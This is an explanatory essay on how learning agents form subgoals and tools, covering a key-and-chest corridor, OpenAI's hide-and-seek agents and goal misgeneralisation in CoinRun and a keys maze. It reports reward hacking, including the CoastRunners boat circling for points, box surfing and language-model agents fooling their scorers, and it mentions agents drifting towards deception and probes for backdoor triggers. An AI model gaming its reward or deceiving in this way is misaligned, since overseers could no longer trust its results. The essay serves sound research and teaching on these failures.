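# How learning systems form their own tools and subgoals, and what this means for human control

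## What subgoals and tools are, and how training can produce them

Designers usually specify what a machine-learning system should achieve, and training determines how it does so. They score a game-playing program on whether it wins, or a code-writing program on whether its code passes the tests, and training adjusts the program to raise the score. The program often comes to work towards things that nobody asked for. A *subgoal* is a state or result that a system works towards in order to achieve something else. A *tool* is an object, program or channel that the system uses or makes to reach a subgoal.

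Most subgoals are harmless, and a system that could not find any would be of little use. They matter to *operators* (the people and organisations that train, run or supervise these systems) because an operator who chose only the final result has not approved the steps and may not have foreseen them. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that learning machines might develop strategies fast enough to baffle their programmers. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) uses his remark as an epigraph.

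### Agents, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, one can work out by hand how a subgoal arises. At each time step t, an *agent*, the system that acts, observes the current state s of its environment and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward* R, which training pushes the agent to make large. A chess-playing agent typically gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. Designers deliberately give no reward for capturing a queen, because an agent rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game.

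The agent's *policy* is its learned rule for choosing actions. The expression π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The policy can be a table in a tiny problem, but it is a neural network in a large one.

Since a move can pay off much later, maximising the next reward is not enough. The agent should maximise the *discounted return*, which adds up all later rewards and counts distant ones for less:

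Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward on the next step counts in full, a reward one step later is multiplied by 0.9, and a reward two steps later by 0.81. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the agent would never walk across a room to fetch something.

The *value* of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy: V(s) = E(Gₜ | sₜ = s), where E means the average over whatever chance is involved. The return now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step, so values obey the same relation:

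V(s) = E(Rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ = s)

Designers set the rewards, but the learner has to work out the values. A state with zero reward can still have a high value.

### A key, a chest and one reward

In this example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells. A key lies in cell 1, at the left end, and a locked chest stands in cell 5, at the right end. The agent starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right per step. It picks up the key by entering cell 1. Entering cell 5 with the key opens the chest, gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9.

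The state consists of the agent's position and whether it holds the key. Work backwards from the chest. In cell 4 with the key, the reward is one step away, so the value is 1. In cell 3 with the key it is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and so on back to the key and beyond. Under the best policy the values come out like this:

| | Cell 1 (key) | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (start) | Cell 4 | Cell 5 (chest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
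| Without the key | – | 0.656 | 0.590 | 0.531 | 0.478 |
| With the key | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 | run ends |

At the start, a step to the left is worth 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.590 and a step to the right is worth 0.9 × 0.531 = 0.478. So the agent goes left, away from the only reward in the corridor.

A learner can reach these numbers by starting with zeros and correcting them after every step by the rule V(s) ← V(s) + α(R + γV(s′) − V(s)), where s′ is the state that followed and α sets how far one experience moves the old estimate. In this example, α is 1 and the learner repeats the same direct run, two steps left and four right. After the first run, only cell 4 with the key has a value, because only the step from there brought a reward. The second run raises cell 3 with the key to 0.9, and the third raises cell 2 with the key to 0.81. The fourth gives a value to cell 1, where the agent has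 just picked up the key. The fifth is the first to give a value to a state without the key, raising cell 2 to 0.656 because the key is one step away. The sixth gives the starting cell its value of 0.590.

Real learners wander, and they have to open the chest by accident the first time. In a corridor of 500 cells, an agent that starts in the middle and steps at random would need more than 400,000 steps on average to do so. Designers are therefore tempted to reward progress as well, a practice known as reward shaping. Google DeepMind (2020) warns that these extra rewards can change which policy is best. They do not if they are "potential-based", which means that each one is a discounted difference between fixed scores attached to the states, so that the extra rewards cancel along any route. Suppose that in the earlier, shorter corridor a designer adds a reward of 0.2 for every entry into the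 key's cell. From that cell, the agent can walk to the chest, which is worth 0.729, or move back and forth between cells 1 and 2 for ever, which is worth 0.9 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.81), about 0.947. An agent that maximises reward will therefore never open the chest.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a very similar case in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

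In the corridor without the extra reward, the key is an *instrumental goal*, which means the agent pursues it because it helps to reach another goal. A *terminal goal* is one that a system pursues for its own sake. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the difference with someone who pockets the car keys to drive to a shop for chocolate. When they hear that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, they no longer have a reason to take the keys.

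We can apply the same test to the chest by removing the lock and recomputing the values. Cell 3 is then worth 0.9 with or without the key. An agent that plans afresh would now go right, while one that has only stored the old values would go left until further training corrects them.

An operator who knows the corridor could have predicted before training that the key would become a subgoal. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) make the general point that the goal and the environment together induce secondary objectives. They draw the situation as a graph of causes and effects and use it to identify which parts an agent has an incentive to observe or control. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses the same diagrams to show that an agent has no incentive to control a variable that doesn't influence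 the reward. Without the lock, the key would be such a variable. These results apply to optimal policies and require a correct diagram, so they may not predict what a partly trained network will do in an environment that nobody has fully diagrammed.

### Compression and planning in words

A subgoal can form when value spreads back from a reward, but programs that write programs can also get one by saving space. Suppose such a system solves a batch of list puzzles, and 20 of its solutions contain the same eight-symbol fragment for sorting a list. Writing the fragment out each time takes 160 symbols. Storing it once and calling it by a one-symbol name takes 28, eight for the fragment and 20 for the calls. A system that favours short descriptions of all its work taken together will therefore put the fragment in a *library*, a stored collection of programs that it can call again, as the program-writing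 system DreamCoder does.

The saving changes what the system can find next. With ten symbols to choose from at each position, a blind guess produces the eight-symbol fragment once in 100 million tries. Once the fragment has a name, that name is an eleventh symbol, and a blind guess picks it once in eleven tries. Sorting the list is now a natural first step towards other results, although nobody ever rewarded sorting itself.

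A language model can form the subgoal of getting the key in another way. If it is told in writing that a locked door blocks its way, it may write that it should fetch the key first, and then do so. The text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers is its *chain of thought*. Value doesn't need to spread back from any particular door, because the model has learned from a vast amount of human writing in which people facing locked doors look for keys. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in small text mazes, one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the route, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run.

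Reinforcement learning on top of this can strengthen or weaken such habits. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) gives three examples of a Llama model that checked its own work and backed out of dead ends after reinforcement learning without any worked solutions to copy. Its maker had already tuned the model to follow instructions, so reinforcement learning may not have created these habits from scratch. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), researchers primed another small Llama model with examples of good reasoning, then trained it by reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Backtracking and checking became more common, while setting subgoals and working backwards from the target became rarer. Rewarding a final result therefore does not automatically make a model write down more subgoals. Perhaps writing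 them down did not help in Countdown.

### Three claims about a subgoal

"The agent has the subgoal of getting the key" can mean quite different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Saying that an agent has the subgoal of getting the key may mean only that its behaviour passes through the state of holding the key. We can check this by watching the agent, but watching it in a single corridor shows very little. The chest is locked and the key is in cell 1, so every successful run passes through cell 1. Even an agent that moves at random holds the key by the time it opens the chest. Swapping the positions of the key and the chest is a better test. An agent that has memorised "two left, four right" will walk to the locked chest and then end on the key. An agent whose behaviour depends on where the key is will go right first.

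Saying that a system has a subgoal may mean that it represents the subgoal internally, so that something in its activity stands for "get the key" and helps to select its moves. Behaviour alone cannot establish this, since a large enough table of states and moves would produce the same behaviour. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) say that a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Some systems have parts designed for such planning. The agent PlaNet, for example, has a learned model of how the world changes and a learned model of reward. It simulates many sequences of actions, scores each one and acts on the best. A single network that turns observations straight into actions has no parts labelled in this way. How far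 such networks plan is an open question, as Ngo and colleagues acknowledge, though they cite several in which the necessary elements have been found. Evidence that a network represents a subgoal has to come from inside the network, and it has to show that the network represents the key as the thing to get next, not only that it registers holding one.

The strongest reading is that the system values the key for its own sake. Ordinary training runs cannot show this, because every reward in the corridor follows picking up the key, so an agent seeking keys behaves just like one seeking chests. Ngo and colleagues expect policies to learn whatever goals correlate most consistently with reward, and they cite a toy environment in which agents kept collecting keys after there were too few boxes left to open. A test therefore has to break the link between the key and the reward, which Arghal and colleagues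 did by removing the door from their maze. The model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

The model may pursue keys without valuing them for their own sake. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it learned an association from training texts, in which keys tend to mean progress in a game. Misreading the maze could also produce some of the same moves. The case for a terminal goal would be stronger if a system demonstrably had the information that the key is useless and still gave something up to get it, in more than one setting.

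### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. They record that activity as a list of numbers, h, in many situations and label each situation, for example "key held" or "key not held". They then fit a formula such as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and b are the numbers to fit and g turns Wh + b into the prediction ŷ. If the probe is right about new situations, the activity contains the information.

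A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. The information may be left over from earlier processing and play no further part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of neural networks, therefore treats probes mainly as a source of hypotheses. A flexible enough probe can also find patterns in noise, so one standard check is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. If the first probe scores 95 percent on the true labels and the second scores 90 percent on random ones, researchers have learned very little from the first.

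The type of probe also affects the results. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to identify what each square of a maze contained, giving them the network's activity and the square's coordinates as separate inputs. On 11-by-11 mazes, a linear probe got 39.1 percent right and a probe with an extra layer got 75.7 percent. They infer that the model encodes its map non-linearly, but that inference looks weak. A linear probe can only add the contributions of its two inputs. It cannot match the coordinates to a location encoded in the activity, so it would do badly however the model stored its map.

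An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a network's internal activity, made to test what that activity causes. Researchers can delete what the probe reads, by subtracting from h its component along the probe's direction w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

They can also copy the relevant part of the activity from one situation into another, or push the activity h along a chosen direction v with strength c (h̃ = h + cv). In cell 3 of the corridor, the agent goes left without the key and right with it. If copying the "key held" activity into an agent that has no key makes it turn right there, the network was using that information.

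A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that deletion may change nothing because the network holds the same information in a second place. A successful push is evidence of influence, but it may work by disturbing several things at once.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can read information from a model's internal activity without being able to reliably control its actions by changing that activity. The researchers put GPT-OSS-20B in a 9-by-9 maze with a key, a door and a goal. Before the model began to reason, a probe could detect with 100 percent accuracy whether it held the key, but the prompt already stated this. After the reasoning, accuracy was 89.5 percent. They then tried to change the model's next move by altering a stretch of internal activity from which they could read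 fairly well how settled the model was on that move. Pushing the activity along a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as pushing in a random direction. Replacing the whole stretch with activity from another decision worked in at most 20.8 percent of cases.

Editing the written reasoning was far more effective. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time when it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. Adding a neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6 percent of cases. Okcu and colleagues tried only certain edits at certain layers, so they do not conclude that the internal activity had no effect. When the model stated its move in the text, its preference had almost always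 settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

Reading a model's internal activations is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that looks for signs that a trigger has set off a hidden behaviour planted in a language model. Given one input with the trigger and one without, the probe scores the one with the trigger higher more than 99 percent of the time. An operator who only wants an alarm can use the probe without knowing how the behaviour works.

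### Predicting results and predicting means

An operator may know quite well what a system will achieve but not how it will do it. A top chess program makes moves that no human could predict, as *Keep the Future Human* (2023) observes, but it will probably win, and it will not generally do anything except play chess.

Yampolskiy argues that even someone who knows the terminal goals of a smarter-than-human system cannot, in principle, precisely and consistently predict its actions. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reprints the proof. If a person could predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. This may be too hasty, because someone who runs a second copy of a deterministic program can predict all of its moves without being clever. The argument also rules out only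 perfect prediction, and *On Controllability of AI* accepts that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance.

We can predict the means an agent will use when only one means works. Anyone who reads the rules of the corridor can predict that the agent will fetch the key, because nothing else opens the chest. If a crowbar in cell 2 also opens the chest, the best route from the start is worth 0.729 instead of 0.590, and the agent no longer fetches the key. A designer who had forgotten about the crowbar would still correctly predict that the agent opens the chest, but would wrongly expect it to fetch the key first.

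Forecasts of results can also fail, because they depend on knowing what goal the system is pursuing. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score in CoastRunners meant finishing the race, so they could have correctly forecast that the system would score well but were wrong to expect it to finish. Forecasting is harder with general-purpose systems because users supply a new goal with each task and, as *Keep the Future Human* warns, a system may also form goals that are only very indirectly related to its training objective.

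## Agents that learned to use boxes and ramps in a game of hide-and-seek

In 2019, OpenAI published an experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek hundreds of millions of times. The agents learned to barricade themselves in with boxes and to get over walls with ramps, although nobody rewarded them for touching either. The layout of the corridor with the key and the chest determined in advance which steps were worth taking, but in hide-and-seek this also depended on the opponents, who were learning too.

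### The game and its reward

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2020), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues describe a simulated physical world with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. The walls and rooms changed from game to game. An agent could move, grab an object in front of it, or lock an object in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. An agent could see objects and other agents only when they were within a 135-degree cone and in its line of sight.

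Each game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody received any reward. On each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders got +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far outside the play area. They received no reward for anything else, including exploring, moving objects and building.

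The hiders therefore had to prepare while the reward was zero. Preparing could become worthwhile only because value spread back from the later steps, as it did from the chest to the key. The agents trained by self-play, meaning against other agents that were learning at the same time. In the reported runs, all hiders and seekers used the same network, which received each agent's team as an input.

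### Six strategies in order

At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to push boxes together or against walls during the preparation phase and lock them there, which gave them a shelter that the seekers could not enter. The seekers took another 75 million games to find an answer, which was to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. The hiders needed only about 10 million more to respond. Before building, they took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them in place. (When Baker and colleagues timed their default set-up separately, it took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to get this far.)

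After about 380 million games, the seekers got round this defence. They brought a box to one of the locked ramps, used the ramp to climb on top of the box, and rode the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" works because the simulator lets an agent propel itself even when it is off the ground, and an agent gripping the box beneath it moves the box too. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter. Technology Decisions' *AI plays hide-and-seek, finds new strategies along the way* reports that this last step took about 70 million more games.

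### How one team's strategy changes what pays for the other

Baker and colleagues call this process an autocurriculum, because the competing agents keep creating new tasks for each other. As an example, suppose that a seeker needs 40 steps (an invented number) to fetch a ramp and get over a wall, and that rewards are not discounted. If the hiders are sealed in a shelter, a seeker without a ramp scores −1 on each of the 144 steps, for a total of −144. A seeker that fetches the ramp loses 40 points and then gains 104, for a total of +64, which is 208 points more than it would score without the ramp.

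If the hiders are out in the open, a good seeker might keep them in view for all 144 steps, and it would lose 80 points by fetching the ramp first. A seeker that has to choose before it knows what the hiders have done gains on average from fetching the ramp only if they seal themselves in during more than about 28 percent of games. Early in training they never do. The rules stay the same throughout, but fetching a ramp becomes worthwhile once the hiders have learned to build shelters. Similarly, the hiders gain nothing by locking the ramps until seekers use them.

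Agents have to discover new strategies by trial and error, and only a very specific series of actions with a ramp brings any extra reward, which may be why some of the stages are so far apart. A new strategy also does not always raise a team's reward. The hiders' reward continued to fall after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all.

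Competition can also favour strategies that don't involve objects. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents competed for bids and revised their strategies after each round. Across 50 scenarios and six models, the agents drifted towards deception, even where honest strategies remained viable.

### How strong the evidence is

Baker and colleagues report the six stages across three training runs. They tracked how far agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked, and these measurements change when the strategies do. For example, hiders lock more boxes during the preparation phase when they learn to defend against surfing. A later study, *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023), found four stages, including shelter-building and ramp use, in a simpler version of the game with a single fixed room.

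The results depended heavily on the set-up. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had one member and there were always seven boxes. Without walls, Baker and colleagues saw four stages when team sizes varied and two when each team had one member. In some of the less varied worlds, the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields. Agents trained with much smaller batches of experience never reached the ramp-locking stage.

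The layouts were random, so the agents cannot have been replaying a memorised series of moves, as an agent in a single corridor might. This is good evidence that their behaviour depended on where the ramps and boxes were. It doesn't establish that the network represented "get the ramp" as a subgoal, because the researchers did not intervene on its internal activity in a way that could test this. In *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019), Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, said it was "not actually clear" that the agents organised their knowledge as humans do.

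### How general the tool use was

Agents can also learn to handle objects without opponents if designers reward them for curiosity. Baker and colleagues tested a simple form of this in the same world. The program counted how often an agent had been in each state and gave larger rewards for reaching rarely visited ones. When the count covered only the positions of the boxes, the agent moved them a lot. When it also covered their rotation and speed, or everything the agent could observe, the agent moved boxes much less, presumably because it had many other ways to reach a new state. A second method, which rewards agents for reaching states that a network predicts badly, did only slightly better with the full observations.

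OpenAI describes the curious agents as moving objects around in a seemingly undirected way, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. Curiosity therefore required a person to pick out which features of the world mattered, though hide-and-seek also required a person to choose a game in which boxes and ramps were useful.

The researchers then trained the agents further on five new tasks, comparing them with agents that started from scratch and agents trained on curiosity. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curious agents at remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall. On the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final score as agents that started from scratch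 but took slightly longer, even though one would expect this task to suit them best.

On the tasks that involved arranging boxes, agents taken from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from later stages. The agents seem to have gained little building skill from hundreds of millions of games that they could apply elsewhere. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were entangled with the rest of what the network had learned. They also reset the network's final layer before each test, which could have destroyed part of the skill. The agents were more flexible within hide-and-seek, where the hiders' reward fell only gradually when there were more ramps or hiders than in training.

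Agents can also learn to use the same tools by starting from general knowledge. *AgentGarten* (2026) reran a version of the game with one hider and one seeker, both controlled by a pretrained model that saw camera-like images, acted by writing short programs and kept written notes between rounds of five games. Hiders were sheltering behind panels by the fourth round, and seekers were using a ramp to climb over walls by the tenth. The 2019 agents had to discover what a ramp does, while the new ones already had abstract knowledge of tools and had to learn to apply it. As *AgentGarten* acknowledges, these figures therefore do not mean that the new agents learn millions of times faster.

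### Learning without a rival

An agent can acquire intermediate skills without an opponent or a reward. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm one example of the state they wanted, such as a block in the left-hand bin. They gave it no easier goals, no demonstrations and no points for getting closer. A policy that moved at random never succeeded at any of the three tasks in 600,000 attempts. Their agent first put a lid on a box after an average of 3,197 attempts, moved the block after 9,329 and inserted a peg in a hole after 15,895.

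Well before those first successes, the arm learned to move its hand, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up. It also learned things of no obvious use, such as flipping the lid. Runs that differed only in their random starting point produced different methods. In one, the arm pushed the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it across, and in another it lifted the block and gently dropped it. Agents that practised on a range of goals chosen by people, from easy to hard, did worse.

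Liu and colleagues could not explain why this worked. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. The method learns a list of numbers ψ(s) for each state s, and another list φ(s, a) for taking action a in that state. Training makes φ(s, a) similar to the ψ of states that the agent went on to reach, and less similar to the ψ of other states. To reach a goal g, the agent favours actions for which φ(s, a)·ψ(g) is large. If φ(s, a) matches the average ψ of the states that follow, with later ones counting for less, then choosing actions in this way amounts to maximising

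Q(s, a) = E(ψ(s₀)·ψ(g) + γψ(s₁)·ψ(g) + γ²ψ(s₂)·ψ(g) + …)

This is the discounted return from the corridor, with a state's similarity to the goal in place of the reward. Nobody designed that reward, and it changes as the agent learns. At the start, all the lists are nearly the same, so every state looks like the goal. When the agent visits some states without finding the goal, training adjusts their lists to distinguish those states from one another. It shrinks whatever they all share with the goal, since that doesn't help distinguish them. The visited states become less similar to the goal, so the agent moves on to places it has not yet ruled out. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful route become more similar to the goal, and the agent repeats the route.

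To test this account, Bastankhah and colleagues gave a patch of one room in a four-room maze the same representation as the goal. The agent often detoured to the patch, even on runs in which it also reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite representation, the agent avoided it and found another route. The effect also appeared without a neural network, when they stored the lists in a simple table for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Learning took about 100 times as many samples when they replaced the lists with a separate similarity score for each pair of states.

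This is better evidence about what drives behaviour than anything from hide-and-seek, but it comes from mazes and a puzzle. If the same account holds for the robot arm, the arm flipped the lid because it had not yet ruled out the states that followed, and the flip may not have been a step towards any goal.

The method also works for teams. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained groups of agents for battles based on the game StarCraft, with the single goal of reducing the enemy's total health to zero. In one of these battles, after 2 million steps, the agents had not yet won but had tried several strategies. By 4 million steps, they were concentrating their fire on one target. In four of five standard settings, only this method, of the three compared, won any battles. The other two rewarded agents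 only for winning, so their agents had almost nothing to learn from.

So new skills can appear without rivals, but rivals push agents to keep learning. In the arm tasks, exploration slowed once the agent could reliably reach its goal, whereas hiders with a good shelter had to learn something new as soon as the seekers learned to use ramps.

### Which strategies people could have foreseen

Chasing and hiding follow directly from the reward. Building shelters and using ramps were also foreseeable possibilities, given that the designers had supplied lockable boxes, time to prepare and ramps that lead over walls. Locking the ramps away is the obvious response. Baker and colleagues expected the strategies to end there, and for about 270 million games they would have seemed right. Anyone who stopped training during that time would have seen no sign of box surfing.

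The simulator's rules allowed surfing from the start, so in principle someone could have predicted it, but the team learned of it by watching. Baker told Inverse that they were "probably the most surprised to see box surfing emerge". Once they had seen it, the hiders' response was easy to predict. Surfing is a mild case of reward hacking, which means getting reward in a way the designers did not intend. It is mild because the seekers still found the hiders, which was the point of the game. Language-model agents have since hacked rewards by fooling the programs that score them. Agents in the hide-and-seek game also found that they could push ramps out of the world through its outer walls.

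A variant of the game shows how a reasonable forecast can fail. Baker and colleagues scattered food in the middle of the area, rewarded seekers for collecting it and penalised hiders by the same amount. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, during the preparation phase, when hiders can move but seekers cannot, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers called this "completely surprising", though it depends only on those two rules about movement, which they had written themselves.

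In the work on single goals, Liu and colleagues also began with a wrong forecast, expecting their method to explore badly. By the following year, Bastankhah and colleagues could use a theory to predict, before running the test, that the agent would go to a patch that only looked like the goal. They still could not have predicted from the theory alone whether an arm would flick the block or lift it.

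## Agents that went on collecting keys they did not need

In 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed a small game on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing AI safety research. An agent in a maze collects keys and uses them to open chests, and it is rewarded only for opening chests. Barnett wanted a simple way to show that an agent can learn a different goal from the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built the game and observed this result, which they reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the tests, the agents went out of their way to collect more keys than they needed to open the chests.

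Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent remains competent in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than the intended goal. This differs from reward hacking because an agent that hunts for useless keys lowers its reward, whereas the seekers that surfed on boxes raised theirs. Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the designers have specified the reward perfectly.

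Barnett predicted the problem, but others have come across it by accident. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, even though it could observe its negative reward. Language models can make a similar mistake without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the model Gopher ten worked examples of sums with two unknowns, in which the model first asked for the missing values. Given a sum with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question, such as "What's 6?"

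### Why collecting every key paid off in training

An agent in the keys-and-chests game picks up a key by walking over it, and each chest it opens uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 different mazes for 200 million steps, so memorising a route would not have helped. They do not report how many keys and chests each maze contained. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, later rebuilt the game with exact numbers:

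| | Keys | Chests | Chests the agent can open | Useless keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical training maze | 3 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Test maze | 10 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

In the training maze, keys are scarcer than chests, so every key can open a chest, and getting keys is the hard part of earning rewards. An agent that grabs every key it sees and opens chests as it passes them will do very well. In the test maze, the same agent spends much of its time collecting seven keys that earn it no reward.

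Langosco and colleagues saw their agents routinely collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent even tried to reach the pictures of its own keys, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the run on that while chests remained unopened. During training, the agents had come to value keys because keys opened chests, and they kept pursuing keys as an end in themselves when extra keys no longer helped them open chests.

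The behaviour appeared in several training runs, but Langosco and colleagues don't report how often their agents collected unneeded keys. The detours also sacrificed little reward. With their discount factor of 0.999, a detour of 100 steps lowers the value of the next chest by just under 10 percent. The agents that tried to reach the keys shown in their inventory gave up much more reward, but they may simply have mistaken those pictures for keys in the maze.

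*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, states that the agent "more highly values collecting keys than opening chests". In the later version, the researchers were more careful and wrote only that the agent "routinely prioritizes" collecting keys.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, another game from the same paper, the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always beside the wall at the right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Unlike collecting keys, which are a means of opening chests, running to the end had only coincided with getting the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the error.

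The researchers trained this agent using an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates the value of each state. The critic gave its highest values to places next to the end wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, leaving the place that the critic rated highest. So even a network's own estimates of value can be a poor guide to what it will do.

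### A habit or a goal

Saying the agent values keys may be an overstatement. Perhaps the network just has a habit of moving towards any key on the screen, because that was a good move in every training maze and nothing ever corrected it. Alternatively, the network may choose its moves because they lead to more keys, in which case collecting keys is its goal.

Psychologists use *outcome devaluation* to distinguish habits from goal-directed actions. An animal learns that an action brings food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable, for example by letting the animal eat its fill, and checks whether it still performs the action when no food follows. As *Predictive representations* (2024) explains, an animal acting for the food should stop, while one acting from habit should continue. Extensively trained animals often continue, according to *Navigation through the complex world*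 (2023).

Running the same test by making the chests worthless could give an ambiguous result. If the agent stopped collecting keys, we could conclude that they were still only a means to opening chests. If it carried on, we would not know whether it had a habit or had come to want keys for their own sake, because either would lead it to keep collecting them.

Silently changing the reward would reveal nothing about these agents. The network receives only the current screen and has no memory, so once training ends, the reward cannot affect its moves. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) suggests devaluing an outcome either by setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The second method requires an agent that can understand the message.

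A better test would change how the agent can get keys. Suppose it first learns, in a separate phase, that pressing a switch releases keys from behind a wall. If we then put it in a maze with the switch but no visible keys, an agent with the goal of getting keys should head for the switch, while one with only a habit of walking to visible keys would have nothing to walk to. We could also give keys a downside, for instance by having each one close off a chest, and see whether an agent that has had the chance to learn this still takes them. The agents already tested kept opening chests, which uses up keys, so if they had a goal, it was to collect keys rather than to keep them.

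Intervening on the network's internal activity would give stronger evidence than any of these behavioural tests. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* makes this point about devaluation. Others have tried to edit a puzzle-playing network's goals this way, but Langosco and colleagues did not try it on the key collectors.

They do offer a formal definition of acting towards a goal. Take a recorded path τ and compare two explanations of it:

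p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

A *device* is a fixed rule that turns what it observes into actions without pursuing anything, and η is how plausible each reward or device was beforehand. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and p_agent is, on average, larger than p_device. The researchers calculated both for paths they constructed in a small grid. The formula gave a path to the wrong location a 99.99 percent chance of coming from an agent with a goal, and a mostly random path a 7 percent chance.

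This does not show whether the key collectors had a goal or only a habit, because the devices in the grid could react only to the type of square in front of them. If the list of devices also included "walk to the nearest key", that device might explain the agents' behavior as well as a goal does. A habit is enough to explain everything that Langosco and colleagues report. The difference would matter to an operator if a new way of getting keys appeared, since only an agent with the goal would have a reason to use it.

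### How much correction it takes

If the agents collected useless keys only because training never corrected them, adding a few mazes with too many keys might stop them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by varying the share of such mazes in training from 0.001 percent to 10 percent. Under ordinary training, agents kept collecting useless keys until about 10 percent of the mazes had too many.

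The agents need not have valued keys strongly to behave this way. Suppose we scale the return to lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training mazes have too many keys. If an agent fails completely in these mazes but plays perfectly in all the others, it loses at most α on average, which is 1 percent of the score range when α = 0.01. If training stops once an agent is within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, then training may stop at an agent that collects every key.

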